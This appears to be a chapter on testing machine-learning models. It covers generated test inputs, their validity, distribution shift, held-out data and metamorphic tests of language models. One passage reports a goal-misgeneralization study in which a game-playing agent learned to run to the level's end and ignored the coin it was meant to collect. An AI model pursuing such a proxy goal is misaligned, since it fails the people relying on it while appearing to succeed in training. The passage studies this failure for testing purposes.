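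The digit results are less reassuring. People could still read more than three quarters of the images that even the classifier with 99.11 per cent accuracy got wrong, so it falls well short if a good system should fail only on invalid inputs. However, the valid images it got wrong were harder to read than those the poor classifier got wrong. People's average confidence was 0.46 for the good classifier's images and 1.52 for the poor one's, on a scale from −2 to 2.

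The survey's design may affect the digit figures, because only one person judged each image and had to choose a digit from 0 to 9. Someone who could not read an image might still guess the original digit, and the image would then count as valid. Adding a "none of these" option and having two or three people judge each image would make the result more reliable.

The researchers also measured how far the frontier lay from a standard digit or a straight road, expecting the distance to be greater for good systems. For misclassified digits, it averaged 10.60 for the good classifier and 10.33 for the poor one, a statistically significant but small difference. For roads on which the car left the lane, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.093). Human judges saw a clearer difference between the digit classifiers. In 77 of 100 comparisons, both judges found the digit from the poor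 classifier's frontier easier to read, while both chose the good classifier's digit in only 4. This is a reason for testers to look at the failures themselves rather than rely on the average distance.

### Searching inside a generative model

Drawing digits as curves works because handwriting consists of strokes, but nobody has such a simple description of cats or lorries. For such images, testers can use a generative model, which learns from examples to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. The set of possible lists is called the model's latent space. Moving a short way through this space changes something meaningful in the image, such as the slant of a digit, whereas changing pixels at random only adds noise.

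Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested image classifiers in this way. One of their methods mixes the numbers for an image of one class with those for an image of another. If the first image is a 5 and the second a 6, a mix of 0 gives the 5 and a mix of 1 gives the 6, at least in the parts that the method mixes. If the classifier's answer changes between them, the method tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and keeps halving the interval to find the smallest mix at which the answer changes. The method keeps the resulting image only if it still closely resembles the 5.

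They also studied truncation, which moves an image's numbers towards the average for the training images. If w is one of these numbers, w̄ is its average, and ψ is a setting between 0 and 1, the new number is

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

For example, if the average is 10 and ψ = 0.6, a value of 30 becomes 22. A lower ψ usually gives more realistic but less varied images. The next table shows results for handwritten digits, with 25 candidate failures for each setting. People judged whether each candidate was a plausible example of its class.

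| Setting | Starting images tried | Valid failures | Starting images per valid failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 504 | 11 of 25 | 46 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 of 25 | 23 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 448 | 17 of 25 | 26 |
| ψ lowered only as far as necessary | 161 | 15 of 25 | 11 |

Without truncation, more than half of the 25 candidates were invalid and so were not true failures. With ψ = 0.6, most candidates were valid, but they resembled one another more closely, so the search may have missed other kinds of failure.

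The last method in the table halved the number of starting images again, but not for small colour photographs, where it needed about 20 starting images per valid failure, compared with 21 without truncation and 7 with ψ = 0.5. Each setting had only 25 candidates, so these figures are too imprecise to justify recommending one value of ψ for other systems.

How well a generative model works also depends on the size and variety of the images. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four generators in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* and could not adapt one of them, SINVAD, to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A generator that works on handwritten digits may not work on medical scans.

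### Valid inputs and correct labels

The main objection to these searches is that many of the reported failures are spurious. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five generators on three classification tasks, using two automatic validators and 220 human assessors. The automatic validators accepted 84 per cent of the generated inputs, but the inputs did not always keep their expected labels.

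A generated image can be valid and still have the wrong label. Suppose a generator starts with a 5 and changes it until it is a clear 6. The classifier correctly labels it "6", but the test records a failure because its expected label is still "5". If 84 of 100 reported failures are valid images and 10 of those have changed into another digit, only 74 are real failures.

Generators that make small changes to existing images rely on the right answer staying the same. Limiting the size of the change makes this more likely, but Mzoughi and colleagues point out that simple distance measures often don't match what people see. Changing a few pixels can close the gap in a 5 and turn it into a different digit, while slightly brightening the whole image changes every pixel and leaves the digit the same.

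An automatic validator can make the opposite mistake. If it accepts only images that resemble the training data, it will reject the neat red 5 on a blue background, which is unlike the training data but clearly a 5. If the statement of purpose includes coloured paper, the tester has then discarded the kind of failure that the model's training makes most likely. Whether a road is a valid input also depends on the operating range. A bend that breaks American highway guidelines may still exist in an old town or a car park, and a company that sells its driving system for use there cannot dismiss a failure on that bend.

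For each kind of failure, the tester should ask human judges whether the input could occur within the operating range and, as a separate question, what the right output would be. The judges should not see the original label or the model's answer, since either could influence them.

Inputs outside the range can still be useful tests. The statement for the chest X-ray classifier requires it to give no result for such images. If it confidently flags a meaningless pattern of grey shapes as pneumonia, it fails an invalid-input test, but this failure should not count towards its miss rate.

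### Doubts about neuron coverage

Some generators try to cover more of the model's internal behaviour instead of aiming directly at failures. Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's small computing units, called neurons, whose output exceeds a chosen level on at least one test input. The idea comes from line coverage. A coverage-guided generator keeps inputs that activate neurons that earlier inputs did not, as a fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code.

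*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on the method. They explain that coverage-guided testing assumes higher coverage makes finding errors more likely, but they list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem, which is a serious gap after eight years of research.

A line of a program often has a definite job, such as charging 15 for a heavy parcel, but a single neuron usually does not. Activating a neuron once therefore gives little evidence that the network combines it correctly with thousands of others.

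High neuron coverage can also conflict with validity. Random noise may activate neurons that ordinary photographs do not, so a generator can raise its score by producing unrealistic images. A team that wants to use neuron coverage should first check, on models with known faults, whether inputs chosen for coverage expose more of the faults than the same number of valid inputs chosen at random. Without evidence that coverage helps expose faults, a coverage figure is a poor reason to stop testing or to trust a model.

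### From the simulator to the road

A search may need hundreds of crashes to find an informative one, so testers of cars and aircraft run nearly all of them in simulators. Riccio and Tonella used only the BeamNG simulator to test how their driving models steered round bends. The simulated roads were flat and ran through green grass on a clear day, so the results do not show what would happen on a real road in the rain.

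A simulator may produce failures that could not happen in reality, for instance because its simulated tyres grip too little. It may also miss real ones. Mzoughi and colleagues mention a fatal Tesla crash in which the system missed a white truck because the sky was so bright. A simulator that always shows the same even daylight could never produce this failure.

Measuring the simulator's error helps a tester interpret the margins. Suppose test-track trials show that simulated distances are within 2 m of the real ones. Run A, with a margin of 7 m, would still meet the requirement in reality. Run B has a simulated margin of 1.5 m, so its real margin could be anywhere from −0.5 to 3.5 m. Run C has a simulated margin of −0.8 m, so its real margin could be anywhere from −2.8 to 1.2 m. B passes in simulation and C fails, but either could pass or fail in reality.

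The tester can repeat some of these runs on a track, using a soft dummy instead of a real car. The sample should include near misses and some runs that passed comfortably, as well as simulated failures. A tester who repeats only the failures can find false alarms but not crashes that the simulator recorded as safe runs.

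## Testing a learned model on data unlike its training data

A search can find failures only among the inputs that its generator can produce. A model in use also receives inputs that no tester designed, such as X-rays from a scanner with new software. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later. To test how a model handles a shift, a tester should first work out what kind of difference to expect, and then needs data from the new conditions or a good imitation of them.

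### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be an input, such as an X-ray, and y its right label, such as "pneumonia". P(x) describes how common each input is, and P(y) how common each label is. P(y | x) is the probability of a label for a given input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input among cases with a given label. The definitions of covariate and label shift below follow *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The definition of concept shift follows *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which calls it concept drift.

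| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example for the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | A software update makes every image darker |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Pneumonia becomes rarer in summer |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | Nothing in particular; P(x) may stay the same | Doctors adopt a wider definition of pneumonia |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because label shift also changes P(y | x). Suppose that a faint shadow is equally common in patients with and without pneumonia. If half of all patients have pneumonia, a patient with this shadow has a 50 per cent chance of having pneumonia. If only 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia, the chance is 5 per cent. This is label shift because the disease looks the same as before, even though the best guess for the image has changed.

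*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms differently. It uses "concept shift" or "semantic shift" for changes in P(y | x) and also for inputs from new classes, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on dogs and cats. A tester should keep new classes separate because none of the model's labels is correct for them, whereas every X-ray still has a correct label after doctors redefine pneumonia.

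### What a rarer disease does to the alarms

Suppose the X-ray classifier flags 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 per cent of those without it unflagged (its specificity). Its developers tested it on equal numbers of patients with and without pneumonia, but only 5 per cent of the hospital's patients have the disease.

| Per 1,000 patients | 50% have pneumonia | 5% have pneumonia |
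|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 45 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Share of patients classified correctly | 90% | 90% |

In symbols, if π is the share of patients with pneumonia, the share of alarms that are right is

sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

The accuracy is the same in both columns, so a tester who reported only accuracy would miss the change. The classifier's statement of purpose is also incomplete because it limits the rates of missed cases and false alarms but not the share of alarms that are correct. A classifier that just met both limits would flag 95 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of those without it. At a hospital where 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia, only one alarm in five would be correct.

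This calculation needs no new X-rays, because sensitivity and specificity stay the same under pure label shift. Real changes often affect more than how common the condition is. If summer cases are milder as well as rarer, their shadows may be fainter and sensitivity may fall, so the tester should also measure sensitivity on some summer patients.

### Listing the shifts and finding data for them

A tester can prepare for distribution shift in five steps:

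1. List the changes that the system's purpose makes likely.
2. Obtain test data for each change.
3. Keep whole hospitals, devices or periods out of the training data.
4. Report the result for the worst group beside the average.
5. Include inputs that belong to no known class.

Tamang and colleagues' list of causes is a useful prompt for the first step. The people who collected the training data may have selected it unevenly, for instance by discarding illegible characters from a handwriting set. The environment may change, as when renewable energy alters the demand for electricity. A new source may measure or describe the same things differently, and new classes may appear. The next table applies this to the X-ray classifier.

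| Likely change | Where the test data could come from |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia becomes rarer | Existing labelled X-rays, sampled so that 5% show pneumonia, plus some from last summer |
| More patients are over 80 | Archived X-rays of patients over 80 |
| A hospital updates its scanner software | X-rays taken after the update |
| Doctors widen the definition of pneumonia | Existing X-rays, relabelled under the new definition |
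| Someone submits an X-ray of a hand | X-rays of other parts of the body |

Papers on selecting test inputs for neural networks cover changes that software can imitate more often than natural shifts, where the data come from another real source. Of the 26 papers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, eleven covered adversarial inputs, which contain small changes designed to mislead the model, and eight covered corruptions such as blur. Only two covered natural shifts, and none covered label shift.

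Zhang and colleagues' own test sets show how much these differ. The table gives the accuracy of three of their models.

| Test set | Handwritten digits | Film reviews | Android malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 87.6% | 99.2% |
| Label shift | 99.0% | 88.0% | 97.8% |
| Natural shift | 92.8% | 78.9% | 84.5% |
| Corruption | 92.1% | 75.0% | Not tested |
| Apps from 2018 and 2019 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 96.3% and 96.4% |
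| Adversarial inputs | 50.1% | 42.9% | 57.3% |

Half the inputs in each shifted set were ordinary ones, so these figures understate how much accuracy fell on the shifted inputs. If the malware detector was right on 99.2 per cent of the ordinary half, it was right on only about 70 per cent of the apps from the other source. Label shift barely affected accuracy, as in the pneumonia example, but the share of alarms that were right may still have changed.

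### Holding out whole groups

Developers usually set aside a random sample of their data for testing. If a classifier is built from X-rays from four hospitals, a random sample puts images from every hospital and scanner in both the training and the test data, so the test cannot show how well the classifier would work at a new hospital. To test that, the developer can train on three hospitals, test on the fourth, and repeat this with each hospital left out in turn. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests on data that differs from the training data, uses this method under the name "leave one domain out".

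The classifier's statement covers only the four hospitals, so the developer also needs ordinary test patients from each of them. Leaving out each hospital in turn instead tests whether the classifier would work at a fifth, and it produces four models, none of which is the one the developer finally trains on all four hospitals. A developer who plans to sell the classifier more widely should therefore keep another hospital's images out of training and test the finished model on them.

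In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) tested models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code on groups of data withheld from training. They collected 8,065 pairs of flawed code and its repaired version, and kept each pair together. They withheld some whole projects, then flaws disclosed in 2024, then some kinds of repair.

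The language model CodeBERT represents code as lists of numbers. The researchers used these lists to measure how far each test item was from the most similar training item. The table compares these distances with the results of a version of CodeBERT trained to detect flaws.

| Test group | Average distance | Pairs with both halves classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 0.49 | 39.5% |
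| New kinds of repair | About 0.65 | 22.5% |
| New projects | About 0.65 | 18.9% |
| Later flaws | 0.705 | 19.8% |

The later flaws were the farthest from the training data, but the model was least accurate on the new projects. Counting each half of a pair separately, it was right on 57.4 per cent of items with later flaws and 51.7 per cent of items from new projects. The ranking is uncertain because the groups contained only about 121 and 148 pairs, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 12 percentage points. Since the researchers withheld projects first, the new projects may also include some recent flaws and so differ from the training data in two ways.

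Distance was still a rough guide to an individual item's risk. Accuracy fell from 83.4 per cent in the nearest tenth of items to 47.9 per cent in the farthest. But a tester who ranked the kinds of shift by distance and tested only the farthest would have missed the most damaging group. Familiar code can also be hard to judge. The model did worst on flaws where a program uses memory it has already released (54.2 per cent), although the training data included plenty of examples and these flaws were only moderately distant from it.

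Ievtushenko and colleagues note that random guessing would get both halves right in 25 per cent of pairs, and conclude from the lower results that the model systematically misclassifies the repair. But their figures suggest that the model mostly failed to distinguish the code before the repair from the code after it. For new projects, the figures imply that it gave the same answer for both halves, and so got exactly one right, in about 66 per cent of pairs. It got both wrong in only about 16 per cent, less often than it got both right.

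### Reporting the worst group

A model can do well on average but badly on one group. *ODP-Bench* includes CelebA, a set of portraits on which models learn to recognise blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training data are women, so a model can fail on blond men and still do well on average. Yu and colleagues therefore use a test set of mostly blond men.

The worst result may also be due to chance. Suppose that the X-ray classifier misses exactly 5 per cent of pneumonia cases at each of four hospitals, and that the tester has 50 cases from each. Any given hospital will show at least five misses, a rate of 10 per cent or more, with probability 0.104. The chance that this happens at at least one of the four is 1 − 0.896⁴, or about 35 per cent. The tester should check the classifier on new patients from a hospital before concluding that it fails there.

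Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the worst groups in advance from earlier research, but their samples are small. The CelebA test set has 180 portraits, so an accuracy of about 50 per cent would have a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. A report should give the number of cases in each group beside its result.

### Inputs from no known class

A model that can only answer "dog" or "cat" will give one of these answers for a fox. To test for this, supplied inputs should belong to none of the known classes, and the tester checks whether the model behaves as the statement of purpose requires. The X-ray classifier should give no result for a hand, and it may need a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs to do so.

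The tester should include inputs that resemble the known classes as well as absurd ones. A photograph of a cat is easy to tell apart from a chest X-ray, so a child's chest X-ray is a harder test for a classifier meant only for adults. The tester should also count how many suitable X-rays the classifier rejects, because a classifier that rejected everything would pass every test with unsuitable inputs.

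An unfamiliar condition does not always form a new class. If a pneumonia classifier's training data included no chest X-rays of patients with a certain rare tumour, the correct label for a patient with that tumour is still "no pneumonia" unless the patient also has pneumonia.

### Separating rules that agree on the training data

Testers also need shifted data because training is underspecified, so models with almost the same score on ordinary test data can behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much the scores of 50 classifiers varied on pixelated images. If those scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst classifiers would typically be about 11 percentage points apart.

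A stress test checks a model under deliberately changed conditions, and its result applies only to the copy tested. A developer who retrains the model should repeat the stress tests, even if the code, the data and the ordinary test score have not changed. Someone with several copies can use stress tests to choose between them, but should then measure the chosen copy on fresh data.

The most informative stress tests distinguish between rules that give the same results on the training data. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of each level, must avoid obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. During training, "collect the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" therefore earn the same reward.

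In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The next table shows which coin positions can distinguish the two rules.

| Position of the coin | Agent that follows "collect the coin" | Agent that follows "run to the end" |
|---|---|---|
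| At the right-hand end | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Halfway along, on the agent's path | Gets the coin | Gets the coin in passing |
| Halfway along, away from the path | Gets the coin | Misses the coin |

An agent that has learned the wrong rule can still collect coins that lie on its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end still collected it in 59.13 per cent of levels with random coin positions. This score does not show that the agent had partly learned to collect coins, because a baseline agent scored 55.50 per cent and the small difference could come from avoiding obstacles better. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept running to the right after passing it.

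The score also counts failures unrelated to which rule the agent learned. An agent that has learned to collect the coin may still die on the way. The 2021 researchers therefore separated levels in which the agent died or got stuck from those in which it reached the end without the coin. Only the second kind of failure is evidence that the agent had learned the wrong rule.

Varying the training levels helped. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level later collected coins throughout the level. This was a simple game with one coin, so a tester cannot assume that a little variety will be enough elsewhere.

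The same approach works for the X-ray classifier. Suppose nearly all the training images with pneumonia came from one scanner model and nearly all those without it came from the other. The classifier might have learned to recognise the scanner. Testing it on images with pneumonia from the second scanner and images without pneumonia from the first would reveal this, but testing it on ordinary images would not.

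### Image benchmarks and their changing meaning

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Two sets of test images from 2019 offer different ways to test models trained on it. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as blur and noise to existing test photographs. Yu and colleagues list 19 corruptions, each at five strengths. ImageNetV2 has new photographs of the same classes, in three versions of 10,000 images.

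Each corrupted image in ImageNet-C shows the same object as its original, so any loss of accuracy must come from the corruption. ImageNetV2 is more like the new data a model usually receives, because its photographs differ from the original ImageNet photographs in ways that nobody designed, but this makes it hard to tell which difference caused an error.

Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the tested model's training data. Blurred photographs are unusual for a model trained only on clear ones, but many newer models have trained on billions of images from the web, where blur is common. If one in a thousand of two billion training images is blurred, the model has trained on two million blurred images, which is more than the total number of images in the ImageNet training set. The blurred images in ImageNet-C are therefore not out-of-distribution for that model.

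Once a benchmark's distortions, such as blur, appear in a model's training data, a high score no longer shows that the model can handle unfamiliar distortions. It still shows that the model can handle blur, which is useful to know if users will submit blurred photographs. *LAION-C* (2025) presents a newer out-of-distribution benchmark for models trained on web-scale data and also reports laboratory tests of people. This benchmark will have the same problem if similar distortions enter future training data. A report on such a test should therefore name the model's training data. If the developer keeps that data secret, the tester cannot be sure that any published distortion is new to the model.

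### Predicting accuracy elsewhere

Models with higher accuracy on ordinary images are often more accurate on shifted images too. To separate this general effect from any special resistance to shift, researchers measure effective robustness. They fit a line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy across many models, then subtract a model's predicted shifted accuracy from its actual shifted accuracy.

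In the next table, with invented figures, the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 1.1 times the ordinary accuracy, minus 20 percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 73% | 5 points |
| B | 90% | 79% | 80% | 1 point |

Model A has greater effective robustness, which may interest a researcher studying whether its training method helps. Model B is the better choice for a user because it makes fewer mistakes under both conditions.

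The measure depends on a stable line, and researchers dispute how generally one exists. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) credits Miller and colleagues (2021) with finding that accuracy in training conditions strongly predicts accuracy elsewhere. It confirms this for most shifted versions of ImageNet, but only among similar models. Models trained on images alone fall on a different line from those trained on images with text. When both kinds were compared together, accuracy in training conditions did not predict accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs.

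*LCA-on-the-Line* proposes measuring how serious a model's ordinary mistakes are. Confusing a husky with a wolf is less serious than confusing it with a lorry, because huskies and wolves are much closer in a family tree of classes. This measure correlated above 0.7 with accuracy on all the natural shifts tested, even with both kinds of model together. It requires a sensible family tree, which may not exist for a yes-or-no question such as whether a patient has pneumonia.

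Higher accuracy in training conditions can also go with lower accuracy in other conditions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) gives an example with coloured handwritten digits, where the colour usually indicated the right answer in training but was less reliable in the test. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted every label exactly, models with higher accuracy in training conditions tended to do worse in the test. The usual positive relationship between the two accuracies returned when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong ones.

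These results are compatible with the near-identical scores of D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers. Ordinary accuracy can help distinguish a model that scores 60 per cent from a similar one that scores 90, but it cannot usefully rank 50 copies whose scores differ by a fraction of a point. A tester cannot predict how far a particular model's accuracy will fall at a particular hospital, even from a strong correlation between models.

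Other methods use a model's outputs on the new, unlabelled data to predict its accuracy. One sets a threshold on the model's confidence and takes the share of inputs above it as the predicted accuracy. Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most worked well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. One likely reason is that a model's confidence may hardly fall when its accuracy does. For another of Ievtushenko and colleagues' flaw detectors, accuracy fell from 68.0 per cent on the nearest tenth of the test items to 53.9 per cent on the farthest tenth, while average confidence fell only from about 81 to 78 per cent. Testers still need some labels from the new conditions.

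### Choosing which inputs to label

Labelling takes experts' time, so a tester may be able to get labels for only 100 of 10,000 new images. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 ways of choosing which inputs to label under five kinds of shift: corruptions, adversarial inputs, later data, natural shifts and label shift. They tested selections of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, an average of 125. The table shows averages over their 22 classification settings, which include unshifted data.

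| How the tester chooses the inputs | Errors found | Error in the accuracy estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | 105 | 73 |
| Model's own uncertainty (DeepGini) | 59 | 36 |
| Random choice | 16 | 2 |
| Neuron coverage | 9 | 14 |

Distance-based surprise compares the model's internal response to an input with its responses to training examples, and favours inputs that seem close to another class. It found the most errors but gave the worst estimates of accuracy, because it leaves out the inputs that the model handles well. On Android apps from 2019, the model was right on about 96 per cent of the whole set but wrong on every input selected this way, so a tester who treated those inputs as a fair sample would have estimated its accuracy at zero.

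A tester who wants both an accuracy estimate and a collection of failures should draw a random sample for the estimate and a separate, selected sample to find failures. The ranking of the methods changed little across kinds of shift but depended on the task. Inputs chosen for neuron coverage revealed fewer errors than random inputs in classification, but more in predicting steering angles (66 against 38).

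Many errors may also have the same cause. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors and treated each group as one fault. To check this, they retrained models on most of the errors in one group. On average, this corrected the remaining errors in that group far more often than errors in other groups. With one classifier of film reviews, distance-based surprise found 123 errors in only two groups. A method that mixes uncertain ordinary inputs with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones found about 35 errors in seven or eight groups. A developer looking for different faults to repair would learn more from the second set.

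### Building tests from shifts seen after release

Tests before release can cover only the shifts that someone thought of. After release, a team can see how the inputs have changed, but it may have to wait to learn whether the model's predictions were right. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which customers will not renew their subscriptions and learns the true answer weeks later.

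Their method recreates the new conditions on older data for which the answers are known. To do this properly, the team must know whether the customers changed or only the records did. Suppose that, of 1,000 customers, 800 regularly listen to music and 200 do not. The model predicts that the 200 will leave and the 800 will stay. If 5 per cent of the 800 and 70 per cent of the 200 leave, the model is right about 760 + 140 = 900 customers, or 90 per cent.

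The next month, the records show 500 active and 500 inactive customers. If 300 people really stopped listening and now behave like the other inactive customers, the team can reweight its earlier results to get an expected accuracy of 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5 per cent. But the inputs would also look like this if the service had failed to match those 300 customers to their listening records and entered zeros. They would still be active, so only 5 per cent of them would leave, and the model would be right on 475 + 140 + 15 = 630 customers, or 63 per cent.

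Leest and colleagues show the effect of assuming the wrong cause. They estimated a model's F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assume that nothing changed | Assume that the customers changed | Assume that only the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
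| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records, after a failed match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both the customer population and the way the data was recorded had changed, accounting for only one change was worse than ignoring both. To account for both, the team reproduces each change separately. It first introduces the same recording fault into the older records, for example by setting the same share of listening counts to zero. It then reweights the customers to match the new population, using only information that the fault did not affect, such as age or country. It then runs the model on the altered records and compares its predictions with the known answers.

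In tests on the music service with missing data, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 13.5 percentage points when the researchers assumed no change, 4.9 when they only reweighted the customers, and 3.0 when they reproduced both changes. Reproducing both changes was usually the most accurate method, but when data were missing, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score of a model that predicts loan defaults.

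The same approach can estimate which fault is most worth repairing. The team runs the test again with one fault removed and compares the scores. In week 6 of a 12-week example, the failed match affected many customers, but repairing it would have improved the score only a little. A wrong code for payment types mattered more. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have found fewer of the customers who left.

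The experiments used real customer behaviour but simulated faults, and in the main tests the researchers assumed that the team had identified those faults correctly. The method had a serious failure when the customers' behaviour changed. In week 8 of the example, the share of customers leaving nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the fall. Reweighting by age or country cannot reproduce a change in how likely otherwise similar customers are to leave, so the team still needs to check its estimates when the true answers arrive.

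## Testing language models by changing the question

Holding out data from one hospital or one year works only if the tester knows what the model trained on. Large language models train on much of the public web, and most developers do not publish a full list of their training data. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* notes that the overlap between training data and test questions is hard to identify and often neglected. The tester therefore seldom knows which inputs are out of distribution, as with image models trained on web-scale data.

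A tester can change a question in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then compare the model's answers to the two versions. As with metamorphic relations for ordinary programs, the evidence comes from the comparison, so the tester doesn't need a list of the training data.

### One problem changed in three ways

Suppose the original question is "A shop posts 12 parcels on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. Each parcel costs 5 to post. How much does the shop pay?" The shop posts 12 + 24 = 36 parcels, so the answer is 180.

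| Kind of change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should leave the answer alone | Replace "shop" with "bakery" | 180 |
| Should leave the answer alone | Put the price before the numbers of parcels | 180 |
| Should leave the answer alone | Add "Four of Tuesday's parcels were red" | 180 |
| Should alter the answer in a known way | Change 12 parcels to 15 | 225 |
| Should alter the answer in a known way | Add "The post office did not charge for Monday's parcels" | 120 |
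| Removes what the answer depends on | Delete the price | None: the model should say that the price is missing |

A model that has memorised "180" passes every test in the first group, so those changes are not enough. It fails when 12 is changed to 15, because the correct answer becomes 225. A model that has memorised the method would get 225, but might answer 180 when Monday's parcels are free. A model that uses every number in the question might subtract the four red parcels and answer 160. If a model answers 180 when the price is missing, it has either remembered the problem or made up a price.

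*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for organising such tests of language software. Testers work through a grid that pairs language abilities, such as handling negation, with types of test. Some tests make changes that should leave the answer the same, and others make changes that should shift it in a known direction. A team responsible for a commercial program that judges whether a text is positive or negative found new bugs with CheckList, although it had already tested the program extensively. In another study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The grid may help, as a fuller specification does, by drawing attention to cases that testers would otherwise overlook.

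### Separating an effect from chance

Language models usually choose each piece of an answer partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model answers the parcel question correctly in 9 of 10 runs, and in 7 of 10 after the tester adds the red parcels. If the addition had no effect and the four errors fell at random among the 20 runs, the two groups would differ by at least this much 58 per cent of the time. With 90 and 70 correct answers in 100 runs each, a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

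These runs show only how the addition affects one question. To make a claim about arithmetic problems in general, the tester needs many questions and should compare the two versions of each. Suppose the tester runs both versions of 100 questions once, and the change turns eight right answers wrong and three wrong answers right. Accuracy has fallen by five percentage points. But if the change had no effect, each of the 11 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur 23 per cent of the time.

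Making many variants of a few questions adds less evidence than it seems to, because a model that finds one variant hard will probably find the others hard too. If n answers come from groups of m variants, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers for estimating accuracy on new questions. With 100 questions, 50 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 answers are worth about 196. Small tests also need care with error bars. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual method makes them too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For a model that gets all 50 questions right, that method gives an error bar of zero.

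### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), shows why the statistics matter. It took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and replaced the names and numbers in each question 50 times to make 5,000 new questions. It tested 25 models. A further set, NoOp, added a statement that sounded relevant but should not affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models.

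| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also stressed how much each model's score varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions.

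That variation is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce it. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, its scores on sets of 100 independent questions will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. ICLR Blogposts shows that the observed scores varied less than this kind of calculation predicts, probably because all 50 sets used the same templates. It also found that only three of the 25 models, analysed individually, did significantly worse on the new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. A comparison of seven models from different families gave weak evidence of a general decline.

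Some of the decline may also come from harder sums. In one template, the original question had 62 toys, while the new versions had between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5 Mini would get all three additions right 82.1 per cent of the time with the new numbers, and 86.6 per cent with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template.

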